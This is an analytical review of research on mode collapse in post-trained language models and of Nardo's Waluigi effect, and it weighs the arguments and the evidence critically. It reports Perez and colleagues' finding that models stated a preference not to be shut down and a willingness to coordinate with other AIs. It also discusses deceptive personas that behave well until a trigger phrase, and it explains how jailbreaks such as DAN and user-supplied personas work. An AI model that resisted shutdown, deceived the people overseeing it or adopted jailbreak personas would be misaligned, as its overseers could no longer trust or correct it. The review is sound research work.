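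Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that changes made when the model is used cannot fix the problem alone. That goes further than their experiment supports, since it changed only whether the model reasoned. The wider format may matter too, since *chat templates*, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, also reduce diversity according to *The Price of Format* (2025). Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, contrary to *Artificial Hivemind*, which had reached a conclusion similar to that of Karouzos and colleagues. A better prompt clearly has some effect, though it may not bring back everything the base model could do.

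The best-known prompting method is *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, which asks the model to state a probability distribution over possible answers. They trace mode collapse to *typicality bias*, the tendency of the people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. The reward formula shows how a small bias could have a large effect. Suppose raters add a bonus of α · log π₀(x) to the true quality of an answer x, where π₀(x) is its probability under the original model. Among equally good answers, the best possible model after training is then

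π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + α/β).

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 3, so two equally good answers that began with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 77% and 23%. This works like lowering the temperature over whole answers, and a user can't exactly reverse it by changing the per-token temperature.

Simply asking a model for all the answers at once may work just as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on a set of simple questions, measuring how much of the range of answers each covered. With up to 100 answers, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89% on a Llama model and 78% on GPT-4o, while the plain request covered 92% and 93%. Rewording the verbalized sampling prompt closed the gap on Llama but not on GPT-4o.

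Changes to training could address the problem more fundamentally. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the loss of variety, which is consistent with the comparison between Think and Instruct. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead changes preference training to counter the way reward maximisation pushes models towards collapse.

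*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats collapse as a failure to match a chosen population. It uses the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent outputs are the same:

C = Σ p².

If a model gives each of 101 numbers an equal chance, its collision probability C is about 1%. If it picks one number 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, C is about 49%. When the target is the even distribution, the second model's C exceeds the target's by 48 percentage points, and any positive gap counts as mode collapse. More fine-tuning data from the target population improved the match in all four models tested, at least among outputs that the researchers could parse. So fine-tuning doesn't have to cause collapse. But this remedy requires samples with the desired variety, and there is no agreed sample of how varied a general assistant's answers should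 be.

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the better of its attempts, so it works poorly when all the attempts are alike. *PRISM* (2026) proposes a method for drawing different correct solutions from a model during training, and reports that this preserved diversity in mathematics and programming where ordinary supervised fine-tuning led to collapse.

### Credit for the name and the evidence

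Recent papers that need a source for the loss of diversity often cite Kirk and colleagues, whose paper was published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper is peer-reviewed and includes a controlled comparison. Karouzos and colleagues cite it but not janus. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also cite Kirk and colleagues.

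| Paper | Words used | Work credited there | Use of janus's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, introduction | "some speculation" | janus | Framing |
| Kirk and colleagues, results | "hypothesised to occur under RLHF fine-tuning" | janus | Test |
| Casper and colleagues | "RL contributes to mode collapse" | Four papers on RL and diversity | Not in the references |
| Karouzos and colleagues | "output diversity collapse" | Kirk and colleagues and two others | Not in the references |
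| *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* | "reduced response diversity" | Kirk and colleagues and two others | None in that sentence |
| *PRISM* | "mode collapse" | West and Potts, Zhang and colleagues and two others | None in that sentence |

None of these sentences cites the essay as evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse. The corrected error persisted for a while in forum discussion, where one poster cited janus's work as evidence of the effects of RLHF and another replied that text-davinci-002 was never trained with RLHF.

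Controlled comparisons are now better evidence than the essay's logs that post-trained models are less varied than base models, that they choose random numbers badly, and that RLHF can narrow a model further than supervised fine-tuning. A paper no longer needs to cite the essay for these claims. The essay is still the primary source for the finding that text-davinci-002 returned to its old ending after janus edited its answer partway through. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both compared finished outputs, which can't show whether a model would recover from such an edit.

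The essay's term has lasted better than its explanation. Papers from 2026 still use "mode collapse" in their titles, but they attribute it to narrow training data, raters' preference for familiar text or the mathematics of reward. janus borrowed the term from research on image generators, and some papers now use "diversity collapse" or "homogeneity" instead. Its meaning has also become less clear. The research group EleutherAI lists O'Mahony and colleagues' paper as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, although "model collapse" is the name of a different problem. A forum post called *you are not immune to mode collapse* conflates the two, tracing the term from image generators to models trained on AI-generated text. Researchers who use the term now have to specify what they measured, because citing janus only shows what it meant in 2022.

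## The Waluigi effect and the argument for it

janus used the word "attractor" for an ending about bugs that kept coming back. Four months later Nardo applied it to a character. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* begins with a more modest claim, which is the effect itself. After developers train a language model to have a desirable property, "it's easier to elicit the chatbot into satisfying the exact opposite". *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which formalises the effect, calls it an "empirical phenomenon" but says only that the opposite *can* become easier to elicit. Nardo's stronger claim is that a chatbot will tend to turn into its opposite if the conversation goes on long enough. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

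Nardo's running example is a chatbot called Bob. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob was lying, perhaps because he lives under a tyranny that polices what people eat and will lead a revolt by the last chapter. A model trained on novels should therefore divide its weight in the mixture formula between a Bob who hates croissants, whom Nardo calls a *luigi*, and a Bob who is only pretending to, a *waluigi*.

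### Rules, reversed traits and villains

Nardo offers three explanations and describes them as one explanation expressed in three ways.

One argument starts from the fact that people tend to write down rules in places where others break them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants probably has more talk of pink elephants than other forums do, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that such gangs exist. Nardo argues that a model learns this pairing of rules with violations and applies it to new rules.

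The elephant example works because hardly anyone discusses pink elephants without a rule against it. Rudeness is common on forums that have no rule against it, so a rule against rudeness could just as well be a sign of strict moderators and polite users. Whether a rule raises or lowers the chance of the forbidden behaviour depends on how common that behaviour is without the rule.

The next explanation treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its strength and direction. Nardo's profile of ChatGPT includes polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), smart (+0.3), deceitful (−0.2) and racist (−0.7). Nearly all the information is in the traits themselves, because "polite" is a very complicated idea and a plus or minus sign takes only one bit. Training or prompting has to supply enough information to pick out the luigi, and changing a few signs is then enough to specify the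 waluigi.

Nardo first measures this information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, but thinks that *semiotic complexity* is closer to what happens in a model:

S(X) = −log₂ P(X),

where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to character X. A character with a probability of one in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. If its probability rises to one in eight once its opposite is on the page, 3 bits are enough to specify it. The claim is then that S(waluigi | luigi) is much smaller than S(waluigi).

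The last explanation is about plots: readers who have met a story's protagonists can guess what the antagonist will be like by inverting them. *101 Dalmatians* introduces Roger and Anita, who love dogs and simple pleasures, and then Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs and wants money and fur. But Cruella is a separate character with her own lines, whereas a chatbot normally writes only the assistant's. The assistant can become the villain only if it turns out to have been one all along, and stories with that twist are much rarer than stories with a villain.

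The three explanations aren't as interchangeable as Nardo suggests, because removing fiction from the training text would affect them differently. Some commenters asked whether developers could prevent the effect this way. It would remove most of the villains, but forums and laws would still mention rules alongside violations of them, as Nardo notes in a later addition to the essay. It would also do little to change how many bits it takes to reverse a trait.

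### What "easier" and "opposite" mean

Someone who wants the opposite character from a trained assistant must also overcome the training. LessWrong users later separated the cost of this, which can be called J, from the cost of specifying the character. The effect then requires

J + S(waluigi | luigi) < S(waluigi).

With the figures above, the opposite is easier to get from the trained model only if J is below 17 bits. Safety training is meant to raise J, and the essay contains no estimate of J.

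Simple traits leave less room for the effect. A user can already get either "kind" or "unkind" from a base model with one word. If "unkind" takes 4 bits from scratch and 1 bit after "kind", the trained model is harder to turn unkind than the base model whenever J is above 3 bits. Specifying the sign also doesn't always take far fewer bits than specifying the traits. One commenter pointed out that a prompt can specify Captain Picard of *Star Trek* in two tokens, so making him evil lengthens the description by half.

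The same commenter found Nardo's definition of the effect bizarre. The commenter argued that OpenAI's training made ChatGPT less likely to be mean in almost all circumstances, and that people notice its occasional meanness because it has become rare. Giving the same prompts to a model before and after post-training could show who is right, but *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* reports no such comparison. Comparing an old chatbot with a newer one wouldn't settle the question, because more capable models understand subtler language, so stranger jailbreaks work on them however training has changed their characters.

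The word "exact" is a problem too. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a chatbot that answers "plant" to every question has no obvious opposite. Reversing every sign in Nardo's profile of ChatGPT gives a rude, rather stupid, racist conservative. But as a commenter observed, DAN, the jailbreak character that Nardo calls "the perfect waluigi", is ChatGPT with less filtering, and is still friendly and informative. It reverses one trait, obedience to OpenAI's rules, and keeps most of the others.

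Nardo says that a waluigi is more a rebel than an evil twin. "Some intuitive opposite" would be easier to defend than "exact opposite", but it would let a defender count almost any bad behaviour as support for the theory. It would also not specify how capable the opposite is. Training could make a model more likely to play a villain without making the villain more competent.

### The attractor conjecture

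Nardo labels the stronger claim a conjecture: "The waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM." The prefix "eigen" comes from linear algebra, but Nardo told a reader to take the essay's mathematical terms loosely. Nardo argues that every line carries some risk of a switch to the waluigi and no chance of a switch to the luigi. If Bob says he loves croissants, the Bob who hates them disappears from the mixture, because he would never say that. But the Bob who only pretends to hate them would also criticize croissants, so criticism never rules him out. Nardo concludes that the model will eventually collapse into the waluigi.

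Commenters soon objected that the risk doesn't stay the same. In one commenter's example, Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of 50%. After n A's in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(Waluigi) = (0.5 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

| A's so far | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance of a B within that many letters |
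|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The last column is (1 − 0.5ⁿ) / 2, which approaches 50% but never reaches it. Sampling letter by letter from the mixture gives the same result as tossing a coin once to choose a character and keeping that character forever, so half of all conversations never contain a B.

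Nardo was right that the evidence is asymmetric, since a single B rules Luigi out while each A only doubles the odds in his favour. But B is also less likely than A, and the two effects balance exactly. At the start, Waluigi's probability has a 25% chance of rising to 100% and a 75% chance of falling to 33%, so its expected value stays at 50%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*, and Nardo later acknowledged that the weights of a perfect Bayesian predictor must behave like one.

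Nardo first replied "you might be right about the maths actually", and then suggested that "attractor" might be the wrong word. Nardo also argued that training would remove waluigis as impulsive as the one in the example, leaving only those that behave perfectly until they meet a particular trigger phrase. That may be so, but it doesn't support the conjecture, since a character like that emerges only if somebody says the phrase, however long the conversation is.

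### Limited memory

Other commenters found a better defence. A language model can process only a limited stretch of text, its *context window*, and once a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest tokens drop out. If the window holds ten letters, the model can use at most ten A's as evidence, so Waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025 and the next letter always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. A switch is therefore certain to happen eventually. If Waluigi says only B after revealing himself, the window will always contain a B and Luigi can't return.

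Nardo took up this defence in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, with a toy model that prints friendly and unfriendly tokens. Its waluigi usually prints friendly tokens at first, but after the first unfriendly token it prints only unfriendly ones. In the long run, the model always ends up in this state.

The long run may be very long, though. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. If each letter in the example is one token and the window is full of A's, the average wait for a B depends on how often Waluigi slips:

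| How often Waluigi says B | Probability of Waluigi | Average wait for a B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | A 617-digit number of tokens |
| 1% | About 1 in 870 million | 87 billion tokens |
| 0.1% | 11% | 8,800 tokens |
| 0.001% | 49% | 200,000 tokens |

So limited memory matters in practice only for a fairly patient waluigi. The wait for a slip is shortest with one who slips a little more than once per 2,048 tokens. A more impulsive waluigi would almost certainly have slipped within the visible text, so the lack of a slip there is good evidence against him, and a much more patient one hardly ever slips.

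The guarantee also assumes that the switch is permanent. If Waluigi went back to saying A and B equally often after his first B, he would sometimes say ten A's in a row, which would push every B out of a ten-letter window and make Luigi possible again. Real language models also give every token at least a tiny probability, so a few lines of good behaviour can begin to restore a character that a bad line had made unlikely. And a chatbot's software can keep its opening instructions in the window however long the conversation gets.

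Fiction also has villains who reform and villains who turn out to have been working undercover for the good side. Nardo guessed that the undercover ones have little weight in the mixture, and added that they would still give users forbidden information while keeping up the act.

Nardo eventually offered a "more pedantic and less dramatic" version, in which "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* says that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating "the dog and the dog and the dog" forever, and that waluigis are not the most likely of these states. This is a considerable retreat from the essay's claim that a long enough interaction ends in collapse.

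### Bing Chat as evidence

Nardo supports the conjecture with observations of Bing Chat's hostile conversations, and says that the chatbot never became polite again in them. One would expect this if a rude line permanently removed the polite character.

Nardo's main example is an argument about *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Fortune (2023) reported that a user asked when the film was showing in Blackpool, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't out yet. The chatbot gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and the current date as 12 February 2023, but maintained that the release was still in the future.

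Conversations that users chose to publish can't show how often the chatbot misbehaved. A commenter noted that the *Avatar* user never tried to steer the chatbot back to being helpful. In other examples, the commenter said, Bing Chat went back to saying that it couldn't discuss a topic and suggesting a web search, until the user coaxed it into misbehaving again.

ChatGPT seems to have returned to good behavior quite easily after misbehaving. Commenters who tried a jailbreak from *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* got one forbidden answer, but ChatGPT behaved as usual on the next request. Another commenter had ChatGPT write a story about an AI called VAUNT. VAUNT frequently took over the world, but about half the time it then became benevolent, some 30 events into the story.

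When told that ChatGPT had recovered, Nardo asked how anyone could know that the refusal came from a luigi and not from a deceptive waluigi. But if a return to good behaviour can always be a disguise, no conversation could be evidence against the conjecture. Bing Chat's failure to become polite again could not be evidence for it either, since politeness would not have been evidence against it.

Simpler explanations for Bing Chat's behavior existed at the time. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the post from which Nardo took the examples, suspected poor fine-tuning. It also raised the possibility that Bing Chat was built on a larger model in which such failures were harder to remove. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about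 which question it was answering, and that the model at times reflected the tone of the user's messages.

Microsoft then limited sessions to five turns, a change it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. Both theories predict more trouble in longer conversations, so the limit is consistent with either. An angry user could have tested them by calming down and apologising. A chatbot that mirrors the user's tone should then calm down too, while one that has collapsed into a waluigi should stay rude.

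### Whether RLHF makes waluigis stronger

Nardo also claims that RLHF will fail to remove deceptive waluigis and may be making chatbots worse. A deceptive Bob who knows that the breakfast police are watching will give the approved answers and earn the same scores as a sincere Bob, so training keeps both.

The argument explains how a waluigi could survive training. Suppose a model starts with equal weights on Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, who is an undisguised villain. If training removes Bowser, the model no longer plays an open villain. The weights on Luigi and Waluigi each rise from a third to a half, so Waluigi becomes more likely overall but not relative to Luigi.

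Training would make the problem worse in the way Nardo fears only if it strengthened Waluigi *relative to* Luigi. A commenter asked how it could. A character who acts like Luigi for a while and then starts ranting about toaster ovens would also earn good scores, yet nobody worries about that character. If its text never differed from Luigi's during training, the rewards did nothing to favour it over him. The same is true of a waluigi who is never active in training.

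Nardo replied with an imaginary population of 1,000 characters, in which the survivors see the badly behaved ones killed and become deceptive to save themselves. The objector answered that training doesn't work like this, and that seems right. Each training step slightly changes the network's one set of numbers, and there are no characters watching what happens to the others and learning from it.

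Another commenter argued that RLHF reduces the weight of each character roughly in proportion to how often it misbehaves, so every waluigi loses some weight and the impulsive ones lose the most. This is a problem for the defence from limited memory, which works best for a character who misbehaves about once every 2,000 tokens. Such a character would misbehave many times in a training run with thousands of responses, so RLHF should reduce its weight.

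The best proposed mechanism also came from a commenter. Suppose part of a network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and the reverse when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive during training, each reward strengthens the whole mechanism, including the half that is never used. A prompt that made the quantity negative could then bring out a stronger waluigi than before. The commenter had found neurons in a small version of GPT-2 whose sign a suitable prompt could flip, and had also trained a program to balance a pole, which became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. Someone replied that incompetence isn't the opposite of competence, since a true waluigi would be good at doing the wrong thing. The commenter presented the idea as a conjecture still to be tested on an RLHF model.

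For experimental evidence, Nardo cites *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which tested models with questions that language models had written. Nardo quotes a forum summary saying that models expressed a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and that most such measures generally rose with model size and the amount of RLHF.

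Those results may be worrying, but they don't clearly show a Waluigi effect, which would be a reversal of what the developers trained for. A commenter pointed out that agreeableness and conscientiousness rose in these tests while Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell, as one would expect from training a model to be helpful. The models' stated desire to replicate themselves also fell with RLHF. A preference for staying switched on isn't necessarily the opposite of helpfulness, since an assistant can't help anyone while it is off. The tests also consisted mostly of yes-or-no questions with single-token answers, so they couldn't show a character changing over a long conversation.

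Nardo also cites "Mysteries of mode collapse" for preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into an attractor, although janus had corrected that essay's claim about RLHF more than three months earlier. Nardo admits uncertainty about how similar the two phenomena are, but this is still an evidence citation under the deletion test. A commenter objected that the models in question weren't RLHF models. Apparently janus, who also commented on the post, didn't catch the mistake.

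Bing Chat is poor evidence about RLHF for a similar reason. Many people on LessWrong believed it had received little or no RLHF, and if so, its behaviour can't show that RLHF makes chatbots worse. Nardo's remaining evidence is that jailbreaks work. This shows that a user can bring out a rebellious character, but not that training made it easier to do so.

One commenter expected most of the problem to go away as training text changed. In early 2023 that text contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so a model had to predict such a character's behavior from human conversation and fiction. If developers added many conversations in which the assistant stayed helpful, or recovered after a small lapse, a model could learn that the usual plot twists don't apply to assistants. The commenter was annoyed that the internet now also contained Bing Chat's conversations.

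## How papers on jailbreaks and opposite personas cite the Waluigi effect

Nardo treated the success of jailbreaks as evidence that training had strengthened a rebellious character. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose that jailbreaks succeed because safety training fails in two ways, neither of which involves such a character.

One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. To refuse, the model may have to disobey a harmless instruction or write something that would rarely come next in ordinary text. The other is *mismatched generalization*. A model sees a far wider range of text in initial training than in safety training, so it can understand some kinds of request that nobody taught it to refuse.

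Wei and colleagues cite Nardo's essay once, as one of nine references showing that jailbreaks have "received widespread attention in online discourse and the media". Their explanation of jailbreaks does not depend on the essay.

They discuss DAN, which Nardo calls the "perfect waluigi", and attribute its success to competing objectives, because the model has learned to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character.

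Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks get around incomplete safety training, whereas Nardo argues that the training itself makes bad behaviour easier to bring out. For Nardo to be right, a safety-trained model would have to comply with a harmful request more often than its base model does under the same prompt. If the base model complied 80% of the time and the safety-trained model 60%, the training would have failed to stop the behaviour, but it wouldn't have made it worse. Wei and colleagues tested only safety-trained chatbots, so their results don't show which account is right.

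Many jailbreaks involve no persona, and Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature responded less strongly to those. Mismatched generalization can explain these jailbreaks, but the Waluigi effect explains little about them.

### From a conjecture to a fact

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, rely on the effect much more heavily. In the version they presented at a cybersecurity conference in February 2026, they assume that a chatbot is a superposition of personalities in which RLHF has made a truthful assistant dominant. They then write that this superposition "almost always tends to collapse in favor of a fixed personality". They support this factual claim about language models only with the words "Waluigi effect" and a single reference, so the reference is an evidence citation.

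Nardo's essay doesn't support "almost always". Nardo offered the collapse as a conjecture, measured no rate for it, and later conceded that the transitions aren't inevitable. Collu and colleagues also changed the claim. Nardo predicted a collapse into the *opposite* of the trained character, but in their explanation the user supplies the personality, which happens to be willing to help with harmful requests. A model that plays whatever character a user describes is behaving as janus said a simulator would. Collu and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, experimented only on finished chatbots.

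Lee, Kondor and Ngo take the idea furthest in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They call the effect an "empirical phenomenon" and set out to formalise it. Their sources for the phenomenon are Nardo's essay, the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page on it, and a 2025 newsletter post titled "The waluigi effect confirmed?". All three are informal publications, and the first two come from the same community. An appendix also cites a magazine article and two research papers for the claim that people often bring out the opposite property through prompts or role play. But bringing out hostility with a prompt doesn't show that training made it easier to do so.

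The paper's definition relies on the essay as evidence that the effect exists. The citation also counts as a test citation because the theorem that follows formalises a mechanism for the effect.

| Paper | Words used | What the citation supports | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | "online discourse and the media" | Jailbreaks have attracted attention | List |
| Collu and colleagues | "almost always tends to collapse" | Personas collapse into one | Evidence |
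| Lee and colleagues, definition | "empirical phenomenon" | The effect exists | Evidence |
| Lee and colleagues, theorem | "formalize a mechanism for this effect" | The origin of the idea they formalise | Test |

Peer reviewers at ICML could check the proofs, but no proof in the paper bears on whether the phenomenon occurs.

### Personas as a pool of distributions

Lee and colleagues define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. In their example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to scenes of petting one. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a language model raises the log-probability of the correct token.

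Several agents combine into one through *logarithmic pooling*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that agent i gives to outcome o. The weights β are not negative and add up to one, and Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Nardo's mixture formula instead takes a weighted average of the probabilities, known as a *linear pool*. Suppose Luigi gives a hostile reply a probability of 1%, Waluigi gives it 50%, and their weights are equal. The linear pool gives 25.5%. The logarithmic pool gives about 9%, because it multiplies probabilities, so one member's very low probability pulls the result down sharply. A theorem about logarithmic pooling therefore doesn't automatically apply to Nardo's mixture, although logarithmic pooling does suit the last step of a language model, which adds up scores for each token before converting them into probabilities.

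Lee and colleagues prefer this rule partly because it can leave every member better off. A member benefits if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. They prove that a linear pool can never benefit some members without harming others. The same is true of a logarithmic pool of two differing agents when there are only two possible outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit both agents. For example, if one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and another gives them 90%, 1% and 9%, an equally weighted logarithmic pool gives about 93.8%, 3.1% and 3.1%. Each agent's average utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32 because the outcome they both favour has become more likely.

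They regard such a pool as a stable coalition and prove that a stable coalition survives any small enough change to the pooled distribution. They then assume that a trained model is such a pool, with personas as its members, and that fine-tuning changes its behaviour only slightly.

### Why more Luigi can mean more Waluigi

To say which personas oppose each other, Lee and colleagues give each one a profile:

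vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − the average of log Pᵢ under P.

The profile is positive for outcomes that persona i makes more likely than average and negative for the others. The inner product of two profiles, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is the average under P of their product at each outcome. If it is negative, the two personas pull the model in opposite directions. The length of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of ⟨v, v⟩.

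When the weights change a little, the log-probability of each outcome changes by approximately

Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o).

Now suppose that Luigi's weight rises by δ while the overall change in log-probabilities has a length of at most ε. If ε is small, something must cancel most of Luigi's extra influence. Lee and colleagues prove that

G ≥ δ‖v_L‖² − (ε + ‖r‖)‖v_L‖ − A,

where v_L is Luigi's profile and r is the error in the approximation. G adds up the weight gained by personas opposed to Luigi, with each gain multiplied by the strength of the opposition. A does the same for the weight lost by personas on Luigi's side. If A is zero and behaviour changes by less than Luigi's extra weight would change it alone, G has to be positive, so at least one opposed persona gains weight.

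For example, suppose there are three possible replies (friendly, neutral and hostile). Luigi gives them probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, Waluigi gives them probabilities in the ratio 1:2:4, and a third persona, which could be called Toad, gives all three equal probability. The pooled probabilities then depend only on Luigi's weight minus Waluigi's.

| Weights | Luigi | Waluigi | Toad | Friendly reply | Hostile reply |
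|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 38% | 29% |
| More Luigi, behaviour unchanged | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 29% |
| More Luigi, less Toad | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 27% |
| More Luigi, less Waluigi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 43% | 25% |

The second row illustrates the theorem. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and the model must behave exactly as before, Waluigi's weight must also rise by 0.1, and Toad's must fall by 0.2. But the hostile reply is no more likely than it was. In the last two rows the model's behaviour can improve, and Luigi's weight rises without raising Waluigi's.

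So the result assumes that behaviour barely changes, but safety training is supposed to change behaviour. If it lowers the rate of hostile replies from 20% to 1%, their log-probability falls by 3, which is far too much for a small-change approximation. Lee and colleagues connect their limit ε to the KL penalty in fine-tuning, and show that for small changes the divergence is about half the squared length. But developers often set that penalty low, which allows larger changes. Training proceeds in small steps, but the theorem would also require each step to raise Luigi's weight by more than the change in behaviour reflects, and the paper doesn't show that this happens.

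The abstract's claim that eliciting Luigi "induces an antagonistic counterpart" is too strong. Even with behaviour held fixed, another friendly persona could lose weight instead, which the term A allows for. Lee and colleagues also single out a case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, and they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. But the weights add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight in this case, Waluigi must lose some. Toad can't lose it instead, because the paper counts a persona with no opposition to Luigi as being on Luigi's side. No update can therefore meet all the conditions of the special case, but the general inequality is unaffected.

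The motivating picture of a stable coalition also excludes exact opposites. Luigi benefits from a pool only if it favours his preferred outcomes even more than he does, and his exact opposite benefits only if it disfavours them even more than the opposite does. No pool can do both, so the Luigi and Waluigi in the table couldn't belong to a coalition that benefits everyone. The inequality doesn't require such a coalition and also covers personas that are only partly opposed, but Nardo's definition uses the phrase "exact opposite".

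Waluigi's larger weight could still matter while he stays hidden, if a prompt could remove Luigi from the pool and leave the other two to share his weight in proportion to their own. In the example, the hostile reply would then have a probability of about 41% before training and 48% after the update in the second row. That increase would be a genuine Waluigi effect. This is the most promising way to connect the theorem with Nardo's claim, but Lee and colleagues prove nothing about such prompts. They analyse a model's choice at a single step, with the preceding text held fixed.

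### Finding the personas in a real model

Lee and colleagues present their Waluigi theorems without experiments. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and write that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components of a probability model, and that these components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network. Readers who know only the abstract could easily miss these caveats.

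Nardo had already met this difficulty with mixtures. Another theorem in the paper states that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be factored into any number of distinct agents greater than one. One can therefore describe the same model as a pool with or without a Waluigi, and its outputs fit both descriptions equally well. A rise in the Waluigi's weight is a fact about the model only if something singles out the description that includes a Waluigi.

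A change in behaviour can also be described in many ways. The theorem varies the weights of fixed personas, but the proof that stable coalitions survive small changes keeps the weights fixed and adjusts each persona slightly until the pool matches the new behaviour. Under that construction, the same fine-tuning step could leave Waluigi's weight unchanged.

An experiment could narrow this down. Researchers would have to identify components in a network before training, without using the theorem to choose them, and check that they combine by logarithmic pooling. They could then follow the weights through training. Persona vectors and features from other studies might be a starting point, though nobody has shown that they behave like members of such a pool.

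### Bringing out Waluigi in order to suppress him

Lee and colleagues' other result, which they call *Waluigi shattering*, has a more practical aim. They compare two ways of making a set of bad outcomes less likely. One is to reinforce Luigi. The other is to bring out Waluigi first, for example by training the model to produce the bad outcomes, and then suppress him. They prove that the second method can reduce the probability of those outcomes more for the same small change in the model.

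The argument is geometric. Let g equal 1 − p for bad outcomes and −p for all others, where p is the total probability of the bad outcomes. Training can change log-probabilities only along directions that are combinations of the personas' profiles. The largest possible reduction in p is then approximately ε times the length of the part of g that lies along those directions. Adding a direction can only lengthen that part.

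Suppose that p is 10%, which gives g a length of 0.3. If the part within reach has a length of 0.18 and ε is 0.1, training can lower p by about 1.8 percentage points. A new direction that contributes 0.24 at right angles to the old ones raises the reachable length to

√(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.30,

so training can now lower p by about 3 points.

This calculation isn't specific to villains and would work with any new direction that correlates with the bad outcomes, including one from another friendly persona. Lee and colleagues also allow both strategies the same ε for the suppression, but they don't count the change needed to bring Waluigi out or the harm the model might do in the meantime.

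The two theorems don't fit together well either. In the first, Waluigi is already in the pool, so its profile is among the directions available from the start and bringing it out adds no new direction. The appendix requires the new direction to lie at least partly outside the old ones, but the main text omits this condition. The advice to summon Waluigi therefore applies only to a Waluigi that training couldn't already reach.

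The closest experiments are those on inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which a model was trained on answers in capitalised Spanish. The trained model wrote Spanish without the capitals if the training prompt had asked for capitals, and capitalised English if it had asked for Spanish, although the training data contained no examples of either.

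Inoculation superficially resembles the method in Lee and colleagues' shattering theorem, since both call up a trait in order to reduce it. But the researchers suspect that inoculation works because models learn only from what they don't already predict. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model already expects Spanish answers, so training on them changes it little. On this explanation, the prompt prevents the model from learning the trait, whereas Lee and colleagues' method strengthens a trait and then removes it. The success of inoculation therefore does not test their theorem.

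### What a direct test would compare

None of these papers measures whether training for a property makes its opposite easier to elicit than it was in the base model. Experiments on emergent misalignment don't settle this, because they trained models on bad answers, and Nardo's claim is about training for good ones.

The basic comparison is between two versions of the same network, one before training for the property and one after. Both would receive the same prompts, and the researchers would measure how often each produces the opposite property. Here are some invented rates of hostile replies:

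| Prompt | Base model | Trained model, no effect | Trained model, Waluigi effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Question with a request for hostility | 60% | 40% | 75% |

The "no effect" column is easy to misread. Training made hostile replies rarer under both prompts, even though the trained model's replies seem to change much more with the prompt. The request multiplies the odds of a hostile reply by 66 in the trained model and by 6 in the base model.

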